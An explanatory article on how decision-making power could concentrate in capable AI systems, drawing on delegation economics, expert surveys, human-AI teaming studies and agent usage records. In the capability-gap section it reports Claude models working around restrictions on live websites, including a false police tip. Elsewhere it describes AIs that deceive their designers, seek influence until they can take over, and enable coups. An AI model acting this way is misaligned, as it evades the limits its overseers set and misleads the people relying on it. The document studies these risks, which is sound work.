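# How consequential decisions could become concentrated in highly capable AI systems

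## What it means for decisions to be concentrated

Decisions would be concentrated in artificial intelligence (AI) if a small number of AI systems, or the few people who control them, made choices that millions of people make now. Loan officers, judges, purchasing managers, caseworkers and ministers each hold a small part of the power to decide what happens to others. This power is spread out partly because reading takes time. A bank with a million applicants needs many loan officers because each one can read only so many files in a day. Software that reads a file as well as an officer does, in seconds, removes that reason for dividing the decisions among many people. People who study the possibility disagree about how likely it is, whether the software or its owners would end up in charge, and whether the change would come in one seizure of power or over years, as people handed over decisions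 little by little for convenience.

A consequential decision is one that materially changes someone's life, money, liberty or safety, or the course of an institution. Refusing a mortgage and closing a hospital ward both qualify. Picking the next song in a playlist does not, even though music services make that choice billions of times. Ranking is a harder case. Choosing the rule that orders everybody's news feed is a consequential decision because it might change an election, even though the order of posts in one person's feed changes almost nothing.

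### Who decides on paper, and who decides in practice

Suppose a manager at an insurance company must approve or reject every claim above $50,000. An analyst studies each file and recommends a decision, and the manager signs whatever the analyst recommends. The manager has formal authority, which is the recognised right to decide, but the analyst has most of the real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

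*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, models this distinction. A principal (the person or body for whom someone makes a decision) and a subordinate each try to find out which option is best, and each succeeds only some of the time. Suppose the manager finds the best option for 10 percent of claims and the analyst for 90 percent. The manager decides the 10 percent. In the other 90 percent, the manager accepts the analyst's proposal whenever there is one, so the analyst decides 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent of all claims. For the remaining 9 percent, nobody has an informed view.

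The manager in this model can reasonably sign without reading the file, provided the analyst wants roughly what the company wants, because overruling the analyst at random would produce worse results. If the analyst's aims differ from the company's, for example because the analyst is taking bribes, the manager should stop signing. The formal right to decide therefore keeps some value even when unused, because the manager can start reading files again or replace the analyst. How much value it keeps depends on whether the manager still has the time and skill to do so.

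Delegation means letting another person or system make a decision, either in law or in practice. Delegation in practice may not require any change to a company's rules, as when an AI system takes over an analyst's role, and it does not appear on an organisation chart. Anyone who measured the concentration of decisions by counting signatures would miss it.

### Concentrated in whom?

"Concentration" can refer to three quite different situations. Mortgage lending in a hypothetical country with 10,000 loan officers making the decisions can illustrate all three.

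In one possible future, banks pass their applications to a handful of AI systems, which decide whether to approve or refuse them. Nobody at the banks could predict the decisions or would notice if the pattern of approvals changed. How badly this can go depends on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend.

In another version, a few people decide through AI systems that they control. Executives write a lending policy, and the software applies it exactly as written to every applicant. The discretion that 10,000 officers used to have, including whether to bend a bad rule, passes to the executives, and the software has no real authority of its own. Stead and Hobbs discuss the political form of this in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist,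 and they point out that heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them. A ruler with loyal AI systems might need far fewer such people, and a chief executive might likewise depend less on the board.

In the last version, all 10,000 officers keep the final say, but each consults the same model or a very similar one. Although nobody is in command, an applicant rejected by one bank will tend to be rejected by the others too, because the officers now make the same errors.

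Real cases will blur these distinctions, but a rough test is to ask whose change of mind would change the outcomes. If an executive wants more loans for farmers and approvals rise the next morning, people are deciding through the system. If approvals stay flat, or the executive can't tell whether the system complied, real authority has moved to the system. And if every bank's approvals change on the day a software supplier updates its model, the officers were less independent than they seemed.

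The distinction between these cases matters because a measure that reduces one risk can increase another. Better alignment makes AI systems less likely to make decisions their owners would reject, but it also makes those systems more dependable tools for a small group of owners with bad intentions.

### Counting the deciders

Concentration has a standard measure. The political scientists Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera used it in 1979 to count the "effective" number of parties in a parliament, and economists use the same arithmetic for market shares. Write each decider's share of all decisions as a fraction *s*, square the fractions, add them up and divide 1 by the total:

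N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The result, N, is the effective number of deciders, which is how many equal and independent decision-makers would give the same concentration as the actual ones. The sum of squares is the chance that two decisions picked at random came from the same decider.

If four AI systems make 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the decisions in some field, the squares of their shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. These add up to 0.30, and 1 divided by 0.30 gives about 3.3 effective deciders. The result is less than four because the largest system makes more than a quarter of the decisions. If 10,000 managers each make an equal share of the decisions instead, two random decisions share a manager one time in 10,000, so the effective number of deciders, N, is 10,000. If the field passed from the managers to the four systems, N would fall by a factor of about 3,000.

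N depends on what counts as one decider. If a single company controls the systems with 40 and 30 percent, and its executives actually determine what both systems decide, the shares become 70, 20 and 10 percent and N falls to about 1.9. The original 3.3 measures concentration among systems, while 1.9 measures concentration among the people who control them, and an account of a field should give both. A million running copies of one model have the same trained parameters and mostly respond alike, so it makes more sense to count them as one decider than as a million, although copies working under different principals' instructions fall somewhere in between. The formula is least useful for the officers who all consult the same model. It gives an N of 10,000 because each officer makes an equal share of the decisions, but the definition requires independent deciders and the officers aren't independent,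 so 10,000 is only an upper limit.

The stakes of each decision matter as much as the share of decisions each decider makes. Suppose 1,000 managers each make 100 purchases of $1,000 in a year, and one AI system makes 100 purchases of $9 million. Each has made 100 decisions, so a plain count gives 1,001 effective deciders, which would mean that decisions are spread evenly. By value, however, the system has decided $900 million out of $1 billion. Its weighted share is 90 percent, each manager's is 0.01 percent, and the effective number of deciders, N, is 1.23.

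Weighting decisions by their dollar value is easy but often works badly, because it ranks a loan for a yacht above an eviction. There is also no agreed way to compare a year in prison with the closure of a factory. The practical answer is to compute N under several weightings and check whether the conclusion changes. Some decisions also determine who will make later ones. A health service's choice of triage model counts as one decision, but its weight should reflect its effect on every patient afterwards.

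### The capability gap

A system gets real authority partly because it is better at something than the people it advises. The capability gap is the margin by which AI systems exceed people at a task, and it has four parts: quality, speed, cost and the number of copies that can run at once. Higher quality gives people a reason to defer. Speed makes it hard to check an answer before acting on it. Low cost can lead people to give a task to a system that does it slightly worse than a person, if the work is good enough and nearly free. The number of copies connects ability to concentration. Even the best judge in a country can hear only one case at a time, so there will be other judges, but copies of the best model could hear every case if there were enough computer chips to run them.

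By late 2026 the gap was very large in some areas and hard to find in others. On October 6, 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven, at a pace no group of mathematicians could match. Three days later Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some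 run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one July case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, as Fortune described in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models and comes from a different company than the mathematical model, so these cases don't show how one model performs on both kinds of task. They do suggest that the gap is widest in work like mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and developers can train a model against that check. Most consequential decisions are more like deciding whether to send a tip to the police, which takes practical judgment.

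### Where the idea comes from

Early writing on the subject imagined the extreme case, in which N is 1 for the decisions that matter most. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world government. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added that a project far enough ahead in AI might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead sufficient for complete world domination, and could use it to form a singleton.

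*What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes how humans could lose control to many AI systems rather than a single one. These systems are good at improving what people can measure, such as profits or reported crime, but poor at achieving what those measures stand for. Companies and governments hand over more and more decisions because the numbers improve. Human reasoning gradually loses influence over where society is heading, and there may be no clear moment of takeover. The second part describes systems that learn to seek influence for its own sake, behave well while that serves their aims, and stop when some shock gives them the chance.

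*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over economies, states and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could seize a state by using AI in place of human cooperation.

Work published in 2026 has focused more on when such concentration would count as a disaster. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions: AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, the group must use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company with an enormous market share meets at most the first condition. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a similar sequence for AI systems: consequential authority passes to AI, meaningful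 human agency erodes, realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone does not complete the sequence, since people may keep effective decision rights and the option of replacing the system.

The same paper proposes a "capability–control gap" between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. This is different from the capability gap described earlier. The paper concedes that neither side has an agreed unit, so the gap is a way of thinking about the problem and can't yet be measured. The concept is still useful because it shows that a system need not outperform people at everything to escape their control. Even a fairly limited system can do so if enough consequential decisions run through it.

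### How experts rated the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which participants see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The study asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

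Two of the 24 risks match the distinction between concentration in human hands and concentration in AI systems. "Power centralization" covers AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those who own or have access to powerful systems. It ranked fourth for severity, at 3.47 out of 5, just below the three risks that tied for first at 3.49. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 18 percent if companies and governments carry on as they are, and at 11 percent if they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Among all participants, 23.5 percent named it as one of their three greatest worries, a higher share than for any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks.

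The category "Loss of human agency" covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. It was not among the five most severe risks, and its chance of catastrophe with precautions was between 5 and 10 percent. None of the 24 categories is specifically about many decision-makers relying on similar models.

There is some reason to doubt the 18 percent estimate. It comes from about 80 participants who called themselves knowledgeable about power centralization, and people who choose to study a danger tend to rate it highly. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 12 to 25 percent. Saeri and colleagues also report sharp disagreement on this risk, which has no historical base rate to guide estimates. The category also includes the unfair distribution of benefits, so the figure is not the probability of a coup.

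The lower rating for loss of agency is weak evidence in the other direction. The ratings covered only five years, and loss of agency is a slow process. The severity scale had ten kinds of harm, including deaths, property damage, financial loss and breaches of privacy. If AI systems made people's decisions but left them healthy and rich, the scale would record little harm except to rights and democratic norms. One participant who picked loss of agency as a top concern expected it to be badly neglected over those five years, and thought that most of the chances to prevent the worst outcomes might come in that period.

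## Why people hand decisions to a more capable system

An insurance manager who approves whatever a well-informed analyst recommends is usually acting sensibly, and the reasoning changes little if the analyst is software. Economists worked out most of this reasoning decades ago in models of bosses and subordinates. Those models explain fairly well why people would hand over more decisions as AI improves, but they are less useful for judging whether people could take those decisions back.

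### Why checking stops paying

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal can learn more by working harder, but the work has a cost. Let E be the principal's chance of finding out which option is best, and e the subordinate's chance. The best option earns the principal a profit of B. The subordinate's favourite earns αB on average, where α is a fraction that measures how far their interests agree. The principal's payoff is then

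E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of the principal's effort

The first term covers cases the principal decides, and the second covers cases where the principal signs the subordinate's proposal. Understanding a case is therefore worth (1 − αe) × B more than not understanding it, and the principal keeps studying only while this gain exceeds the effort.

If α is 0.9 and the subordinate finds the answer half the time, understanding a case is worth 55 percent of B to the principal. That falls to 19 percent if the subordinate finds the answer 90 percent of the time, and to 10 percent if the subordinate always finds it. The principal's incentive to read the files has then fallen by more than four fifths, while the formal right to overrule is unchanged. Aghion and Tirole also list overload and urgency as factors that shift real authority to subordinates. AI plausibly worsens both, since one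 system can send a manager more proposals in an hour than a department used to send in a month.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the main benefit of giving human subordinates the formal right to decide is that they put more effort into finding good options when their boss can't overrule them. A company doesn't need to motivate an AI system that way, so it has less reason to give the system that right.

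### How large a difference in aims is worth accepting

Suppose a person has to choose a number, such as the size of a loan, and the harm from a bad choice grows with the square of its distance from the ideal number. The person is right on average, but the errors have a variance of 4, which means a typical miss of about 2. An AI system's errors have a variance of only 1, but the system aims at a point that lies a distance b from the person's ideal. Its total miss is b plus a random error. Squaring that sum gives b², the squared error, and a cross term that averages out to zero, so the expected losses are

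- person decides: 4
- AI decides: 1 + b²

Delegation reduces the person's loss when 1 + b² is below 4, which means b must be below √3, or about 1.73. If the AI's error variance falls to zero, the limit rises to 2. In general, the limit is the square root of the difference between the two error variances, so a wider capability gap makes it rational to tolerate a larger difference in aims. A system with b = 1.5 and an error variance of 3 would produce a loss of 5.25, and the person should turn it down. If its error variance fell to 1, the loss would be 3.25 and the person should accept it, even though its aims would still be just as far from the person's.

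Better AI can't raise the limit above 2 in this example, because a person who misses by 2 has no reason to accept a system that always misses by more. The limit can go higher if the person also counts the time spent deciding as a loss, or if their own skill declines. If they count that time as 3 units, the system's loss is compared with 7 instead of 4, and the limit rises to 2.45.

The example leaves out the option of asking the AI for its estimate and then deciding for oneself. If the person knows b and the AI reports honestly, this is the best choice, because the person can subtract b and reduce the loss to 1. But an adviser who expects the subtraction can exaggerate to offset it. The listener then discounts more heavily, until only vague advice is believable. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal does better to delegate to a better-informed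 agent than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, give the intuition that the distortion in what the agent reports is an order of magnitude larger than the distortion in what the agent would choose.

Whether this carries over to AI depends on whether the system anticipates the user's correction. If a credit model scores every farmer five points too low, a user who knows about the error can add the five points back. A system that predicts how its reader will react, and words its advice accordingly, is much closer to Dessein's adviser.

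People also hold on to decisions more than theory suggests they should. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's laboratory experiment, a manager chose among three projects, but only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. Their interests matched in three situations and clashed in the fourth. In theory, a manager who delegated should have given the worker a free choice if the chance of matching interests was above 70 percent, and ruled out one project if the chance was between about 52 and 70 percent. Managers imposed tighter limits when interests were further apart. But they often kept the decision and asked for advice instead, and how closely interests matched had no clear effect on whether they did so. The advice was also better than theory predicted, because workers almost always told the truth when they had no reason to lie.

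### When b is hidden

Nobody can directly observe b, the difference between an AI system's aims and those of the person delegating to it. Suppose the person believes b is zero on average, with a standard deviation of s. The expected loss from delegating is then 1 + s², so this uncertainty adds as much expected loss as a known difference of size s. Someone whose s is above 1.73 should keep the decision, and evidence that reduces s can be worth as much as a more accurate model.

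That calculation only helps people whose beliefs about b are roughly right. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategic games, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. Good predictions earned a bonus. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. People also expected GPT-4o's choices to reflect their own tastes, and those with more experience of such systems predicted no better.

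Suppose someone in the worked example sees only half of the true difference. A system with b = 3 looks as if it has b = 1.5, so this person expects a loss of 3.25, delegates, and suffers a loss of 10. Making the system better aligned can also do harm. At b = 4, the same person would see a difference of 2, expect a loss of 5, and keep the decision, for a loss of only 4. Improving b from 4 to 3 therefore leads the person to delegate and raises the loss to 10. He and his colleagues derive the same perverse effect in their own model. GPT-4o is now an old system, and they acknowledge that newer ones may behave more as people expect, but they think people will keep projecting their own tastes.

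A system might also hide its aims deliberately. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a risky treatment that helps 40 percent of patients. Treating a patient who benefits scores 1, and treating one who doesn't loses 1. The designer gives an AI one new attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent, and the AI reports what share of each group would benefit. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who benefit, the AI reports this truthfully, and the designer gains 0.4 per patient. At worst, the AI falsely reports that two thirds of the larger group would benefit and nobody in the smaller one would. The lie is consistent with everything the designer already knows, because two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent. The designer then treats the larger group, where nobody benefits, and loses 0.6 per patient. Treating nobody scores zero, so using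 the attribute is worthwhile only if the designer puts more than 60 percent of the weight on the good case.

Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit how many cases the AI can affect. If a quarter of the patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that singles out 1 percent of them, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1 percent. The limit also means that an honest AI can help only those same patients.

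All these calculations concern one type of decision. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, prove that trusting an agent with every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. Roughly, a principal who learned exactly what the agent believes and wants would have to end up agreeing with its ranking of the options. Trusting it with a particular type of decision can be rational even when its aims differ greatly from the principal's. They also point out that a capable agent faces different problems from the ones its principal would have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations, so its record on the principal's problems may be a poor guide to how it will handle the new ones. A company can move from narrow to broad trust without noticing if it approves a system for invoices and then lets it handle contracts because it did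 the invoices well.

### Whether a person improves the AI's decision

A company could have people and AI decide together instead of choosing between them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments on such combinations, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone.

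The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed both the person and the AI working alone, beating the person by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One research team had used the same experimental design for several tasks. On photographs of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to overrule the AI, which would explain both results.

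The problem doesn't seem to have faded, although the 2022–23 studies in that collection showed no overall effect either way (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the comparison for experiments with generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 1,955 effects from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled separate parts of the task, although that comparison is exploratory. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong, but the result closely matches the earlier one from an almost entirely different set of studies.

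In medicine, how much an AI helps clinicians depends on how they work together. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a later trial with 70 clinicians, in which the clinician and the AI each gave an independent opinion and the AI then wrote a comparison of the two. Clinicians scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when they gave theirs first, compared with 75 percent with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly different from the assisted groups. The better procedure brought clinicians much closer to the AI's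 score, but there is no sign that their involvement improved on what the AI achieved alone.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), in which 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models. People alone got 55.5 percent right, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4o alone and 39 percent for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points, enough to beat GPT-4o alone, and working with Llama raised them by 16. People improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve, so they weren't merely copying its answers.

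Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to older data on 1,621 people who had received a recommendation and an explanation but couldn't talk to the AI. On every question the AI got wrong, these people did worse than they would have done alone. A clerk who receives a score and a paragraph of reasons is in much the same position. Both models in the conversation study are also far less capable than those of late 2026, and people have less to add when the AI is further ahead of them.

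How much people add to a more capable AI's judgment depends on how they combine what they know with what the AI tells them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat their own view and the AI's as separate pieces of evidence, even though both draw largely on the same facts. Above a certain level of AI ability, the AI alone does better than these people do with its help. If their information overlaps almost completely with the AI's, that level is their own ability. People who combined the two views correctly would always add something, however capable the AI became.

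These experiments score everyone against answers fixed in advance, so they don't measure how much a person helps guard against a system whose aims differ from ours. A human check that lowers accuracy by a few points could still be worthwhile as protection against such a system, provided that the person would notice the problem. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes noticing less likely.

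### Rivals that don't wait

Even a manager who thinks human review is worth paying for may not be able to afford it. Suppose two insurers each handle a million claims a year. One pays people $40 to review each claim, and the other pays $1 for an AI system to do it. The second can spend the $39 million it saves each year on lower premiums, and the first must do the same or lose customers. This can happen even if nobody at either company believes that AI should decide claims. *Gradual Disempowerment* relies heavily on this kind of competitive pressure to explain why people would keep giving up influence when they could see where it was leading.

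Militaries face even stronger pressure to hand over decisions when seconds count. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile without a person approving each shot, because a ship that waited for approval might be sunk. But few military decisions have to be made that quickly. A government can take a day to decide whether to go to war without losing to one that decides in a minute, unless the faster side strikes first.

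The commercial argument also depends on conditions that often fail, such as low liability costs. If unreviewed decisions led to one extra court award of $100,000 for every 2,000 claims, they would cost the faster insurer $50 a claim, and it would lose money to the insurer that kept human reviewers. At one award per 10,000 claims, the cost would be $10 a claim, and the faster insurer would again have the advantage. The outcome depends on how often courts find against the company and whether it can insure itself, both of which a legislature can change.

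Regulation protects human deciders by imposing the same cost on every competitor. A law that requires a human reviewer adds $40 a claim for every insurer it covers, so none of them gains an advantage over the others by going without one. But foreign rivals may escape the law, and firms may comply by hiring reviewers who have no time to review. Rival armies have no legislature above them, and an agreement to keep people in charge would be hard to verify because handing decisions to an AI system can take only a few lines of software. Customers can also protect human deciders by paying for them. Some patients will pay more to have a doctor decide, but a manufacturer buying steel is unlikely to care who set the price. A company with loyal customers or little competition can also keep a slower, human process for years.

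Competition corrects some differences in aims. If an insurer's AI system approves fraudulent claims, the insurer loses money and will fix or replace the system. But if the system rejects valid claims from people who rarely appeal, the insurer profits, and competition pushes it to keep the system.

### Skills that fade

A company that regrets delegating work to an AI needs people who can still do that work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues measured how quickly that ability can decline. They studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the clinics' experienced doctors found at least one adenoma,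 a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

The study compared results over time and was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may have changed too, and the six-point fall has a wide margin of error. But handing over decisions could plausibly make people less accurate through lack of practice, which would give them a new reason to keep handing decisions over. If lack of practice raises the person's error variance in the earlier example from 4 to 9, the largest tolerable b rises from 1.73 to 2.83 with no change in the AI.

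A profession can lose skill even if none of its current members do, because junior staff often learn on routine cases, which are the first to go to a machine. In twenty years there may be no senior staff to take back the hard cases. Employers may not foresee this. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, working with AI narrowed the gap between people who did well alone and people who did poorly alone by about 59 percent, so a manager who sees only assisted work has less reason to pay for people who are good without it.

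### Whether delegating is itself a form of control

A serious objection to calling delegation a loss of control is that it can give people more control. People who hire an accountant have more control over their money because more of what they want done gets done. On this view, an owner who gives ten thousand decisions to an AI system exercises control on a scale that no owner could manage alone.

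One objection to comparing AI systems with doctors and lawyers is that the comparison holds only while the person delegating can judge the results and take the decision back. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that delegation to doctors and lawyers is partial, open to challenge and backed by professional liability, whereas delegation to a language model may have none of these features. They concede that nobody yet knows how often people act on a model's advice without checking it. The contrast is also slightly overstated, since most patients can't judge a surgeon either and rely on other surgeons, courts and licensing boards to do it for them. An owner of an AI system could rely on outside auditors in the same way, if the auditors could assess its decisions without depending on a similar system.

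Judging decisions by their results also takes a long time when the results are slow to appear. A bad mortgage may take five years to default, and by then the bank may have dismissed its loan officers. Aghion and Tirole analyse a related case, in which a principal can stop a project that has already started, but only at a loss. Suppose the principal loses 30 by stopping the project and gains 10 from the better alternative in ordinary cases and 100 in serious ones. The principal will step in only in the serious cases, which is a reasonable form of control. If lost skills and dismantled departments raise the loss from stopping to 120, the principal will never step in, despite still having the formal right to do so.

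Sometimes whoever delegates a decision never had the power to change what the system does. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, observes that standard theories of delegation assume an organisation can revise the limits it sets, but that this assumption fails when a company rents a model whose limits the vendor chose. Park tested an open-weight model before and after alignment training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to, and leading commercial models were at least as rigid. In this case, the control that the renting company lacks belongs to people at the vendor, not to the AI.

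Dessein shows that keeping a veto over an agent usually leaves the principal worse off than giving it up, unless their conflict of interest is extreme. A principal who gave up the veto for this reason would lose the power that makes delegation a form of control. But the model covers a single decision by an agent whose bias everybody knows. Someone who expects to make thousands of decisions through one system, and isn't sure what it is aiming at, can use the early decisions to find out. Doing so is worthwhile only if they can still stop the system once they know.

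## What usage records show about who decides

If people hand over more decisions as AI improves, AI companies' records of customer activity should show it. Most of the detailed published evidence comes from Anthropic, and much of it concerns Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming. An AI agent uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, instead of only answering questions. People using Claude Code still mostly choose what to do, while the agent mostly chooses how to do it. The records are much weaker evidence on whether people can keep control of what gets done once they let the agent decide how to do it.

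### Planning and execution

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person writes about four prompts, and Claude works for a while after each one. A language model read the transcripts, listed the meaningful decisions in each, labelled them as planning or execution, and attributed them to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take or what counted as finished. Execution decisions concerned matters such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions but 20 percent of the execution decisions.

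An accountant, for example, might decide that a script should match invoices to payments and flag every difference above $10. Claude would then pick the programming language, write the code and run it.

Decisions look more concentrated when measured by the effective number of deciders, N, than they do from these percentages. If every session contains equally many decisions and Claude counts as a single decider, N is about 1.6 for execution decisions, because Claude's 80 percent share squares to 0.64. For planning decisions, Claude's 30 percent share squares to 0.09, so N is about 11, compared with 235,000 if all the users made their own plans. The users' individual shares are too small to affect either result. N exaggerates the concentration here, because copies of Claude were following different users' instructions and many of the decisions were as minor as naming a file. But N can still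 be very low in a field where people make most of the decisions, if all the decisions they give up go to the same system.

Claude took more actions between prompts when it made more of the decisions. An average prompt led to about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. That fell to about eight when the user made more than 80 percent of execution decisions, and rose to about 16 when Claude made more than 80 percent of planning decisions.

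Experts gave Claude more to do with each prompt than novices did. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, while a novice's led to about five actions and 600 words. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand from how precisely the user framed instructions, what the user asked it to verify, and who tended to correct whom. Of novice sessions, 15 percent ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as code that passed its tests, compared with 28 to 33 percent of sessions at the intermediate level or above.

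The people who understood the task best handed over the most work per instruction, which fits better with the view that delegation can be a form of control than with the view that people delegate mainly because they are out of their depth. But the measure counts a precise, detailed prompt as a sign of expertise, and such a prompt also gives an agent more to do. Measured expertise and the amount of work delegated would therefore tend to rise together even if experts were no more willing to delegate. This problem remains even though Anthropic found the same pattern within every kind of work and every band of task value.

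### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, while users with 750 sessions used it more than 40 percent of the time. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is the work that follows one prompt), compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions.

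Anthropic's explanation is that people start by checking each step and later let the agent run while they watch for problems. This makes sense, since someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who dislike automatic approval may stop using the product before they reach 750 sessions. It is also hard to tell how closely anyone is watching. At ten actions per turn, interrupting 9 percent of turns means about one interruption per 110 actions. Whether that is enough depends on how often the agent makes mistakes.

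On the most complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35 percent of the cases where Claude stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches. The user then picks one, so the decision would probably be recorded as the user's. But Claude decides whether to ask and which options to list, which gives it some of the real authority.

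The same study sampled 998,481 actions from Anthropic's API, the interface that businesses use to build Claude into their own software. A person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic's researchers found that it sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. But some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

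Only 0.8 percent of the actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared to be irreversible, and nearly half were in software engineering, where people can test the result. Agents were therefore making few high-stakes decisions in early 2026. But a rate per action can make the risk per task look smaller than it is. If irreversible actions were spread at random, a task with 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, though, so many long tasks include none and some include dozens. A reversible mistake also still does harm if nobody notices it.

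### Decisions about people's own lives

People can't test a decision to leave a spouse the way programmers test code. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. Researchers can rarely tell from a chat log what someone values, so the study mostly measured "disempowerment potential", or signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. A doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions also has this potential, even if every prescription is right.

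A language model rated each conversation for three types of potential, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user relies on Claude to say what is right and wrong | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
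| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

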